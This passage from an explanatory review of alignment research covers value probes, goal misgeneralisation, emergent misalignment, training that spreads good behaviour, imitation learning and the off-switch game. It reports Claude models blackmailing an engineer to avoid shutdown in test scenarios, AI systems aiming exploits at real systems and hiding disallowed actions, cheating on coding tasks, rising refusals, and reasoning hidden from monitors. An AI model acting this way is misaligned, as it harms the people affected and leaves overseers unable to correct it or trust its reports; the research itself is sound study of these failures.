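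Japan was the only country where the advice was more group-minded than the survey answers, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to outdated stereotypes, but advice that varied too little between countries would have the same effect. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the two scoring models agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575, and some of the survey questions were loose matches, such as using attitudes to divorce to judge advice on arranged marriage.

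Models may know more about local values than their advice suggests. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two other recent models on the values of 40 countries. The models were good at placing countries where recent surveys put them, but unreliable on how those countries' values had changed. Even so, knowing a country's average values isn't enough to advise a person who lives there. A Nigerian woman who asks whether to keep her job after marrying may disagree with most of her neighbours, in which case advice based on their opinion would not serve her values.

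### Evidence from inside the models

None of these results shows whether a model's knowledge of values affects what it does. Researchers can look for that knowledge with a *probe*, a simple formula trained on the model's internal numbers to estimate, for example, how strongly a text expresses curiosity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model might never use it. A stronger test is *steering*, which changes the internal numbers in the direction the probe identified. If the model uses the information, its choices should shift in the predicted way, and by more than they would after a random change of the same size.

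In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ten values in six small open models, using only abstract discussions of each value. The probes also detected the values in stories that never named them. Steering the models towards a value changed their decisions in concrete situations but not how they interpreted abstract descriptions of the value. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) steered eight models along a direction derived from records of past good and bad deeds. In seven of them, adding the direction made moral choices more likely and subtracting it made selfish choices more likely. On a separate set of moral stories, both changes worked in only five models.

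These experiments are good evidence that representations of values can influence a model's choices, though some studies have not ruled out simpler explanations. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that removing a moral concept from a model's internal activity damaged its writing about that concept most, but did not yet include a comparison with removing a random direction.

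A model's answers can also differ from what its internal activity indicates. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave Gemma 4 12B a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing for treatments that never happened. The model rated the doctor's possible motives for reporting the fraud, and probes estimated the same motives from its internal activity. On their scale, 1 is the level for texts that state a motive outright, and 0 for texts that state its opposite. The results below are for a doctor who reports the fraud within the clinic.

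| Motive | Probe | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wanting to harm the colleague | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The model rated the doctor as more virtuous than the probe readings indicated. Its malice rating was lower than people's, but the probes showed no evidence that it internally represented more malice than it reported. When the doctor in the story had a grudge, both the probe reading and the rating for malice rose. Steering could raise the self-interest and malice ratings to human levels, but the duty rating barely changed until the steering was strong enough to distort the other ratings.

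Barnett's argument relied on models giving their judgements openly. Wu and Shi's results suggest that a model's answers can be systematically more positive than the information it has. But they studied one fairly small model, and this kind of probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

### From judging to acting

The most direct test is to give models a task. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues on seven models and found equally orderly rankings, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition in which, if a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving lives in a particular country.

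A model can rank an outcome highly in a questionnaire without working any harder to bring it about, at least when the work is a short piece of writing. If the rankings worked like human goals, models should have written better for outcomes they ranked highly. AI judges that weren't told which outcome was at stake preferred those entries 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since urging them to try hard produced the preferred entry 76.8% of the time. Some consequences did affect their writing. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor.

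Other preferences do affect what models choose to do. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. More capable models again had more consistent preferences. All 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. Given two otherwise similar questions, a model would choose the one without an unwelcome answer about 86% of the time. A model may therefore explain very well why honesty matters and still choose a question that lets it avoid giving bad news.

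People's choices also often differ from their stated values. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the values people claimed on a questionnaire correlated at only 0.41 with those they favoured in the dilemmas, compared with 0.32 for models. Choices are therefore a better guide to values than self-description. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) likewise found that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions substantially better than the preferences they stated.

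*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the gap between models' moral judgement and their conduct widens sharply when they act autonomously. In simulated companies and other stress tests, models that did well on tests of moral judgement sometimes acted destructively when their goals conflicted or they came under social pressure. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had warned that good judgement would not guarantee good conduct, and these results support that warning. They don't establish that the models were secretly pursuing other goals, since a model could also fail by giving too much weight to its instructions or losing track of what mattered.

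Barnett was right that developers can now get a usable judge of everyday outcomes without writing down what people value. It is still unclear whether that judge could safely guide a powerful optimiser, because moral tests mostly use situations people have already thought of. A more demanding test would have a system search for the plans a model rates most highly, then give people the time and information to look for flaws in them. Researchers would also have to put the model in the situations it had judged, with usable tools and an incentive to do the wrong thing, to find out whether its values guide its actions.

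## How far training in one domain carries over to others

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they train it to behave well in some and rely on that behaviour carrying over to the rest. It may not carry over, because several goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and scores only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10 points. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still ran competently to the end of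 the level but generally ignored the coin on the way.

The reward function was correct, so this wasn't reward hacking. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same points in training, and running right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call the failure *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes, while an agent that forgets how to jump can only have accidents.

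They also defined "goal" precisely by comparing two explanations of the agent's moves: either the agent is trying to maximise some reward function, or it is an unoptimised mechanism that produces those moves. They count a case as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little of the intended reward but the goal-seeking explanation still predicts its moves better than the mechanism explanation does.

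A raw score can make failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the misplaced coin in 59.1% of levels. But a player who ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Agents were much more likely to go for the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. If an agent that runs right hit half of the misplaced coins by accident, it would lose only 1% of its reward by ignoring the coin, so a very small incentive can change what an agent learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

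Varied training helped less in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. An agent trained with the cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere, and agents kept relying on location until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area in training. In another maze, the training reward was a yellow line. When the agent later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, and the training data fit both goals.

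An agent can also learn to pursue a means as if it were the end. Langosco and colleagues built a maze where an agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, the agent routinely gathered all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned nothing.

### Narrow training with broad effects

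Training a language model on one narrow task can change its behavior on others in ways no one intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors *fine-tuned* a set of models, or trained the finished models further, on a small collection of examples in which an assistant answered requests with insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then wrote insecure code themselves and also gave toxic and harmful replies to general prompts. This effect, known as *emergent misalignment*, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

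Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. A flaw that harms someone when a programmer slips it into their software can help students when a teacher uses it in class. The models seem to have generalised from the code's apparent purpose as well as from the code itself.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes an explanation that several research groups favour. Language models can imitate many characters, or *personas*, and fine-tuning can make one of them more prominent. The sort of malicious person who would write sabotaged code would also give nasty answers to questions about other subjects. Experiments cited in the paper found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to toxic personas, and steering models along these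 directions increased misbehaviour across a wide range of tasks.

The persona account can also explain *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell a model to misbehave while they train it on bad examples. After training, the model misbehaves less without such instructions, perhaps because obeying an odd instruction is only weak evidence of bad character.

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a model on inaccurate and unsafe medical advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's score fell by 0.35 on a health test and by 0.46 on a set of general alignment questions, so the damage was at least as bad outside medicine as within it.

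### Rewarding good behaviour in one domain

If bad behaviour can spread like this, good behaviour might too. To test this, Jagadeesh and colleagues chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and care about irreversible risks. They had a language model write realistic conversations that called for these traits in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a user writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease can't find a study that the assistant cited earlier. A good assistant would withdraw the claim and not invent another citation. In another, a warehouse director wants to impress visitors by brightening the lights on 620 robots within 50 minutes, which would mean updating the robots' software while they work. A good assistant would look for a safer way to impress the visitors.

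The team replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary reinforcement learning run with these conversations and rewarded answers that met written criteria for the trait. They trained a comparison model on ordinary data alone, using the same amount of computing. They then varied the domains and the reward.

| Conversations in the 5% | What earned reward | Tests | Result against the comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
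| All twelve domains | Beneficial traits | 53 separately built tests of alignment and benefit | 44 better (30 significantly), 3 significantly worse |
| Health only | Beneficial traits | 19 tests outside health | 17 better (14 significantly), 1 significantly worse |
| All except health and science | Beneficial traits | Health and mental health | Gains similar to those from the full set |
| All twelve domains | Generic helpfulness and following instructions | 10 representative tests | No significant gain |

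The average improvement on the 53 tests was 9.1 percentage points. Most strikingly, the model in the health-only run cheated less on impossible coding tasks, even though none of its added conversations were about programming. Its score for avoiding such cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, a large gain but still far from 1.

The generic helpfulness run matters just as much because it used the same conversations as the full run and changed only the reward. Rewarding the beneficial traits produced significant gains over that run on 7 of the same 10 tests. The model therefore had to be rewarded for handling ethical dilemmas well, not just exposed to many of them in training.

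Jagadeesh and colleagues examined several other explanations for the improvement, including that the model had simply learned to refuse. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But on prompts that neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. Refusals therefore explain at most part of the improvement, though nearly doubling them in everyday chat is a drawback.

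A model might also behave better because it recognises a test. Sixteen of the 53 tests used prompts drawn from real use, and the trained model did better on 14 of them, so the gains weren't confined to artificial prompts. But the average gain on those sixteen was only 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 on the other 37. The tests differ in other ways, so this gap doesn't prove that the model behaved better because it recognised a test, though the researchers don't rule that out.

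It is also hard to judge how different the tests were from the training. A test for deception about code looks nothing like a conversation about turmeric, but honesty helps with both. This overlap is part of Jagadeesh and colleagues' hypothesis that many alignment tests depend on a few broad traits. Their direct evidence for such traits is modest. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between pairs of alignment tests was 0.11, which is more than chance would produce but less than we would expect if one trait governed most of the tests.

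The trained model also scored 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on a software engineering test, so the training didn't make it less capable. This also means some of the gains, particularly on medical questions, may have come from greater competence instead of better values.

Good behaviour also became harder to undo. A prompt telling the comparison model to act as a bad medical adviser cut its average score on five health and mental health tests from 0.40 to 0.14, while the trained model's score fell only from 0.46 to 0.34. Fine-tuning the trained model on bad medical advice lowered its score on alignment questions by 0.07, whereas the same advice had lowered another model's score by 0.46. But that other model had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so an ordinary reinforcement learning run might have given some of the same protection.

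Academic researchers found a similar effect in a much smaller model. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a 7-billion-parameter model that would help with any request and fine-tuned it on 500 helpful answers and 500 safe ones. In some versions, all the safe answers came from one category, either harassment or illegal acts. These versions became safer across a general benchmark, including in categories the researchers had filtered out of the training data.

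Del Pinal and colleagues also varied the ethical theory behind the safe answers, writing four constitutions based respectively on consequences, duties, virtues and subordination to people. All four produced the wider improvement, but the constitutions that gave the best results after broad training weren't always the best after narrow training. A developer who compared them only on familiar kinds of request could therefore pick one that does worse on unfamiliar kinds.

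### Showing the reasons for good behaviour

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios where an AI agent at a company discovered that it was about to be shut down and could use blackmail to prevent it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this mainly to safety training that had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which Claude had no tools. They think that in a situation unlike those chats, the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about badly behaved machines. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the scenarios when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

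As a first fix, the researchers generated thousands of scenarios resembling the tests, kept the answers in which the model did not misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then measured how often it committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Added training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, 30 million tokens | 15% |
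| Near-copies with better-reasoned answers, about 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Near-copies with better-reasoned answers, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting step | 19% |

The plain near-copies had surprisingly little effect, even though each showed the right action in almost the same situation. To get better-reasoned answers, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model that wrote the examples extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to let people make the final decision, then removed those instructions before training. The actions in the new examples were just as good as before, but the answers were more likely to discuss the ethical stakes, while the old ones had often just ignored the chance to misbehave.

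In the advice data, the user faces a dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight, and asks Claude what to do. Claude isn't under threat and only talks, so the conversations are quite unlike the tests. Training on them still matched the results of training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour.

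Most of the benefit depended on a rewriting step in preparing the data. After drafting an answer, Claude compared the conversation with the relevant part of its constitution and revised the answer to fit. Without this step the rate was 19%, worse than with the plain near-copies. Jagadeesh and colleagues found a similar result in their control, though they trained with rewards, while Kutasov and colleagues mostly trained on examples to imitate. In both cases, conversations about dilemmas helped little unless the training also favoured good answers to them. Rewriting may have changed what Claude recommended as well as how it argued, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of giving reasons. The near-copies are better evidence of that value, because the model resisted temptation in both versions.

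Training on near-copies of a test can also make the test unreliable, because a good score may no longer mean that the wider problem is gone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. It still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, though the two models differ in other ways.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried training a model on documents before any example conversations. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behaved admirably, many of them in ordinary but difficult conversations. Training on both kinds cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmless behaviour. They got a smaller gain by adding unneeded tools and more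 varied instructions to some chat-based training tasks.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of documents more closely. A *model spec* is a document that describes how a model should behave, and *midtraining* is a stage between learning to predict text and learning from example conversations. The two studies share some Anthropic researchers, so they aren't fully independent.

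Their simplest experiment fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on identical conversations in which an assistant expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, one copy had been trained on documents attributing these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents attributing them to a liking for American things. The affordability model then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the America model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Like the CoinRun levels, the cheese conversations fit more than one goal, and the documents determined which one each model learned without any change to the conversations.

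Li and colleagues then tested models in scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail tests, in which an AI agent finds out that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm. Training on documents and then on example conversations cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training only on example conversations with step-by-step reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. These tests were closer to the training than they may seem, because the spec directly addressed fear of being shut down and the idea that ends justify means. The advantage of adding documents can also disappear with enough data. When the researchers greatly increased the number of example conversations with reasoning, one model's rate came close to zero without the documents.

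They also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one added many detailed subrules, about as long in total as the explanations. Adding either explanations or subrules reduced misbehaviour, but explanations did more to prevent models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. One Qwen model did this at a rate of 20% with rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

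### Where the effect faded

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a less successful experiment. The researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 synthetic documents, about 340 million tokens, describing AIs that faced a choice and acted well. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that acted badly, and a third on neither set. All three then received the same further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

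The models ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions from the same source as the documents. The gap was smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly further from the documents. The model that had read about good AIs did about the same as the one that had read about bad AIs on five of seven chat-based tests. The model that had read about bad AIs did better on a test of concern for human wellbeing. The three models' average scores were not significantly different on tests in which they acted as agents.

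Oddly, models trained on either set of documents had chat scores at least as good as those of models trained on neither. The researchers suggest that stories about any misbehaviour may make the issue more salient to a model, so that it learns good habits faster in later training. They call the results preliminary. They tried only one collection of documents, which may have been the wrong kind or too small.

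Lindsey (2026), writing that December in *Interpretability team priorities update*, judged from Anthropic's own experience that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems had aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. This assessment is an expert's judgement, not a measured failure rate, and it comes from a team that has put a lot of effort into investigating failures. It still matters because it concerns the models people were using at the end of 2026, while *Teaching Claude Why* mostly reports experiments on much older ones.

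The two Anthropic accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues found a few kinds of training that carried over well, after trying many that didn't. Developers who simply train on an ordinary set of good examples may get results like the 15% or 19% in the table.

### What seems to decide how far training carries

The studies used different models, data and tests, so comparisons between them are rough, and the controls within each study are more reliable. Those controls suggest that giving reasons helps, since better-reasoned answers had a far larger effect than plain ones when the actions were equally good. But reasons aren't sufficient, because the documents in OpenAI's midtraining experiment also explained why the AI had turned down the alternative, and their effect still faded. Written explanations don't seem to be necessary either, since Jagadeesh and colleagues got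 broad gains by rewarding good answers.

The amount of text doesn't explain the difference between the document experiments either. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, while Li and colleagues used 41 million in experiments that worked. The training that followed the documents is a more likely explanation. Li and colleagues added example conversations of good behaviour, and found that the documents and conversations together worked much better than either alone. Kutasov and colleagues showed that the effect of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI next trained its model on maths and code, with nothing to connect the stories to the model's own conduct. A direct test would train the same model separately on each company's documents and keep everything afterwards the same.

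The content of the documents may matter too. Anthropic's described Claude or the principles it should follow, while OpenAI's described fictional AIs in made-up predicaments. But Anthropic's fictional stories also helped, even when the AI in them wasn't Claude, which is some evidence against this explanation.

Variety helped the CoinRun agent because a few misplaced coins ruled out the wrong goal, which more examples of the usual kind would not have done. The unused tools in Anthropic's training may have helped similarly, by showing the model that the same standards apply when it has tools. A wide range of subjects seems less important, because health conversations alone improved behavior in coding.

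Training often has less effect as new situations become less like the training data. OpenAI's midtraining effect shrank step by step as the tests became less like the documents, and reward models trained on one set of helpfulness comparisons were less accurate on another. But in the last result above, the gain carried over between medicine and programming, which are very different subjects. Transfer may depend more on whether a new situation calls for the same trait than on whether it looks the same. For example, admitting that a citation doesn't exist and admitting that a coding task is impossible both take honesty.

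Some transfers are between closely related settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is useful evidence that a fix for deception can reduce deception elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the fix would make a model fairer or more careful.

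### Values or habits

Habits can also transfer broadly, so broad transfer does not show that a model has learned values. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the right and did so on every new level, but this was the wrong goal. Similarly, a model that had learned to be wary and decline anything delicate would do well on many alignment tests across subjects without caring about what people want.

Moving the coin exposed the agent's goal because it separated two things that had always gone together. The equivalent for a language model is a situation where behaviour that is usually good does harm, such as caution that leaves a sick person without information they urgently need. Jagadeesh and colleagues' check on prompts that neither model refused partly addresses this, and it suggests that the model had learned more than to refuse. But the model also refused more often in ordinary chat, so some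 of what it learned seems to be a habit of caution that it applies even where caution isn't needed.

Other results also suggest habits that depend on familiar cues. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better when the scenario called the AI Claude. Even after training on the constitution, Anthropic's models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think".

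By contrast, Del Pinal and colleagues found that narrow training changed more than refusals. A model trained on consequentialist answers to one kind of harmful request also agreed significantly more with consequentialist statements than with statements about following duties. The cheese experiment showed a similar spread from particular preferences to a general outlook. But agreeing with a statement is easy, and a model can know or endorse a value without acting on it.

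The most demanding tests in these studies threaten a model with replacement or instruct it to give bad advice. Good conduct under such pressure is better evidence of something like a value. But researchers are still scoring what the model does and writes, and its written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how it reasons. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As that ability grows, tests that look for deception in a model's written reasoning will miss more of it.

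## How correction improves what a system has learned

A system can copy its teachers almost perfectly and still fail once it acts alone, because its mistakes take it into situations the teachers never showed. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so recordings of good driving contain little about what to do with two wheels on the verge. A program trained on those recordings will eventually steer slightly wrong and drift towards the verge. It has few training examples from that position, so it is more likely to steer wrong again, and each error takes it further from the situations in the recordings.

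### Teaching a learner on its own path

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how costly this can be. Suppose a task has T steps, each step can cost at most 1 point, and the learner acts differently from the expert in a share ε of the situations the expert meets. The learner's total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as

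T² × ε

One factor of T appears because the learner has T chances to make its first mistake, and the other because an early mistake can spoil every step that follows. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the formula gives an upper limit of 100 points, which would mean every step going wrong. If the learner has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it will get about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average.

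Now suppose the learner's error rate is 1% in the situations it gets *itself* into. The limit on the extra cost becomes

u × T × ε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1, the extra cost is at most 1 point instead of 100. To see why, imagine the learner acting for a while and then handing over to the expert. Extending the learner's turn by one step adds at most u, and only if it errs on that step, so the average addition is at most u × ε. Extending the turn T times gives the formula.

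The advantage depends on mistakes being recoverable. If an expert can steer back from the verge within a few seconds, u is small. On a cliff road, one wrong turn can ruin the rest of the trip, so u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), trains the learner on the situations it gets itself into:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a policy to copy them.
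2. The policy performs the task, and the program records the situations it meets.
3. The expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken.
4. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the program keeps the policy that does best in a separate check.

The expert can also take control part of the time in early rounds, so that the first, weak policies don't fill the data with situations a better policy would never meet. The guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × T. The error rate in the guarantee is the lowest that any single policy could achieve on all the situations collected. This may be higher than the error rate on the expert's own path, since steering back from the edge of the road can be harder than staying in the lane.

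Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A learner that only copied a human player did no better with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the copying learner often got stuck against obstacles. The expert it copied, a planning program, always jumped from a distance, so the data never showed how to escape when right beside an obstacle. With DAgger, the learner reached such spots itself and learned from the expert's labels how to get free.

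DAgger needs an expert who can name the right action in any situation, including ones they would never get into themselves. It also copies actions without learning what they are for. If the racing game added a shortcut, the system couldn't tell from the labels whether the player wanted to finish quickly or to stay on the main track.

### What a push tells a robot

A correction can also be evidence about the objective. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm that carries a coffee mug too high above a table. A person pushes the arm down, worried that the mug will fall and break. An ordinary arm gives way, then returns to its planned path as soon as the person lets go, so they have to keep pushing. The arm in the paper treats the push as a sign that its objective was wrong.

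The arm bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and takes the result as its estimate of the path the person wanted. For each feature of the path, such as its height above the table, it then calculates

new weight = old weight + α × (total on the corrected path − total on the planned path)

where α sets how far one correction moves the estimate. Suppose the arm starts with a weight of 0 on height, so it doesn't matter how high the mug goes. Adding up the height at ten points gives 3 metres for the planned path and 2 for the corrected one. If α is 0.5, the new weight is 0.5 × (2 − 3) = −0.5. Height now counts against a path, so the arm replans the rest of the journey closer to the table without another push.

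The rule comes from the noisily rational model of choice. Pushing takes effort, so a person who pushes probably thinks the new path is enough of an improvement to justify that effort. Ten people tried both kinds of arm on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, keeping it near the table and keeping it away from a laptop. With the learning arm, they pushed with less force and for less time, and the arm moved more like they wanted. They rated how well it understood them at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the ordinary arm, but they didn't find it any more predictable.

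The experiment avoided the hardest part of the problem, which is working out what a person wants to change by pushing the arm. The researchers told participants which path to aim for, and gave the arm only two features, its speed and the one that mattered for the task. In a real kitchen, a push that lowers the mug might also move it away from a laptop, and the arm would have to guess which change the person wanted. Bajcsy and colleagues expected robots to need to seek out information to resolve this ambiguity. Their arm didn't do this, because it kept only a single best estimate of the objective.

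### A game with a shared objective

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), also called an *assistance game*, gives a robot a reason to seek that information. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues introduced it in 2016. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the three principles behind CIRL: the robot's only aim is to fulfil human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

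As in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the robot updates the probability of each possible goal after each action the person takes, but here the person may act partly to teach the robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses the example of a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. A first block that fits both shapes would not help the robot work out which one the person wants, so a person who wants help will start with a block that fits only the intended shape. A robot that expects this can learn the goal from one move.

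The same theory shows when a chatbot should ask a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines the reward in a conversation as the value of meeting the user's goal minus a penalty for the actions both sides take to meet it. Suppose a user asks for a table at "the Italian place", the right booking earns 10 points, the wrong one earns nothing, and asking a question loses 1 point. A chatbot that is 80% sure which restaurant the user means expects 8 points from guessing and 9 from asking, so it should ask. If it is 95% sure, it expects 9.5 points from guessing, so it should book without asking.

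*AssistanceZero* (2025) points out that standard RLHF doesn't encourage clarifying questions because it rewards single answers that raters like. The paper applies assistance games to Minecraft, where an assistant has to help a person build a structure without knowing the design. This approach requires a model of how people respond to the assistant's actions, which RLHF doesn't need.

### Why uncertainty makes a system accept correction

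Switching a robot off is the most drastic correction, and a robot that is sure of its objective has a reason to prevent it because, as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what changes if the robot is unsure how much the person values the action it is considering.

The robot can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the person judges perfectly, the person allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

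If the person misjudges a share e of both good and bad actions, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 as long as e is below 40%. So even a fairly unreliable judge is worth waiting for, but only because the robot is so unsure.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting is better if the judge errs less than |
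|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |

In this example, the robot should defer whenever the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot information about the action, and extra information that takes nothing to get can't make a rational decision-maker's choices worse. Deferring wouldn't have this benefit if lightning hit the switch at random, because lightning doesn't depend on whether the action is good.

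They also derived a formula for people who make mistakes. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

σ² × S − |μ| × C

S measures how sharply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the chance that the person will overrule the robot's best guess. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool has little doubt about what to do, so σ is small. Whether the toddler pressed an override button would depend little on how well the car was driving, so S is small too. By the formula, the car then does better to ignore the button, which seems right.

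Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with too little confidence in its estimates will be bad at choosing which action to propose. The loss from these poor choices grows with the number of actions available.

### When the incentive runs out

The argument assumes that the robot's uncertainty covers the things it might be wrong about. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that programming errors in the possible rewards can remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. For example, if a programmer accidentally gives "this action is harmful" a prior probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero however many times people press the switch, and the robot treats every press as a human mistake. Carey argued for systems that accept shutdown under weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working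 correctly, so that safety doesn't depend on the whole prior being right.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The machine is uncertain only about the colour, so it would accept correction about that but not about making paperclips.

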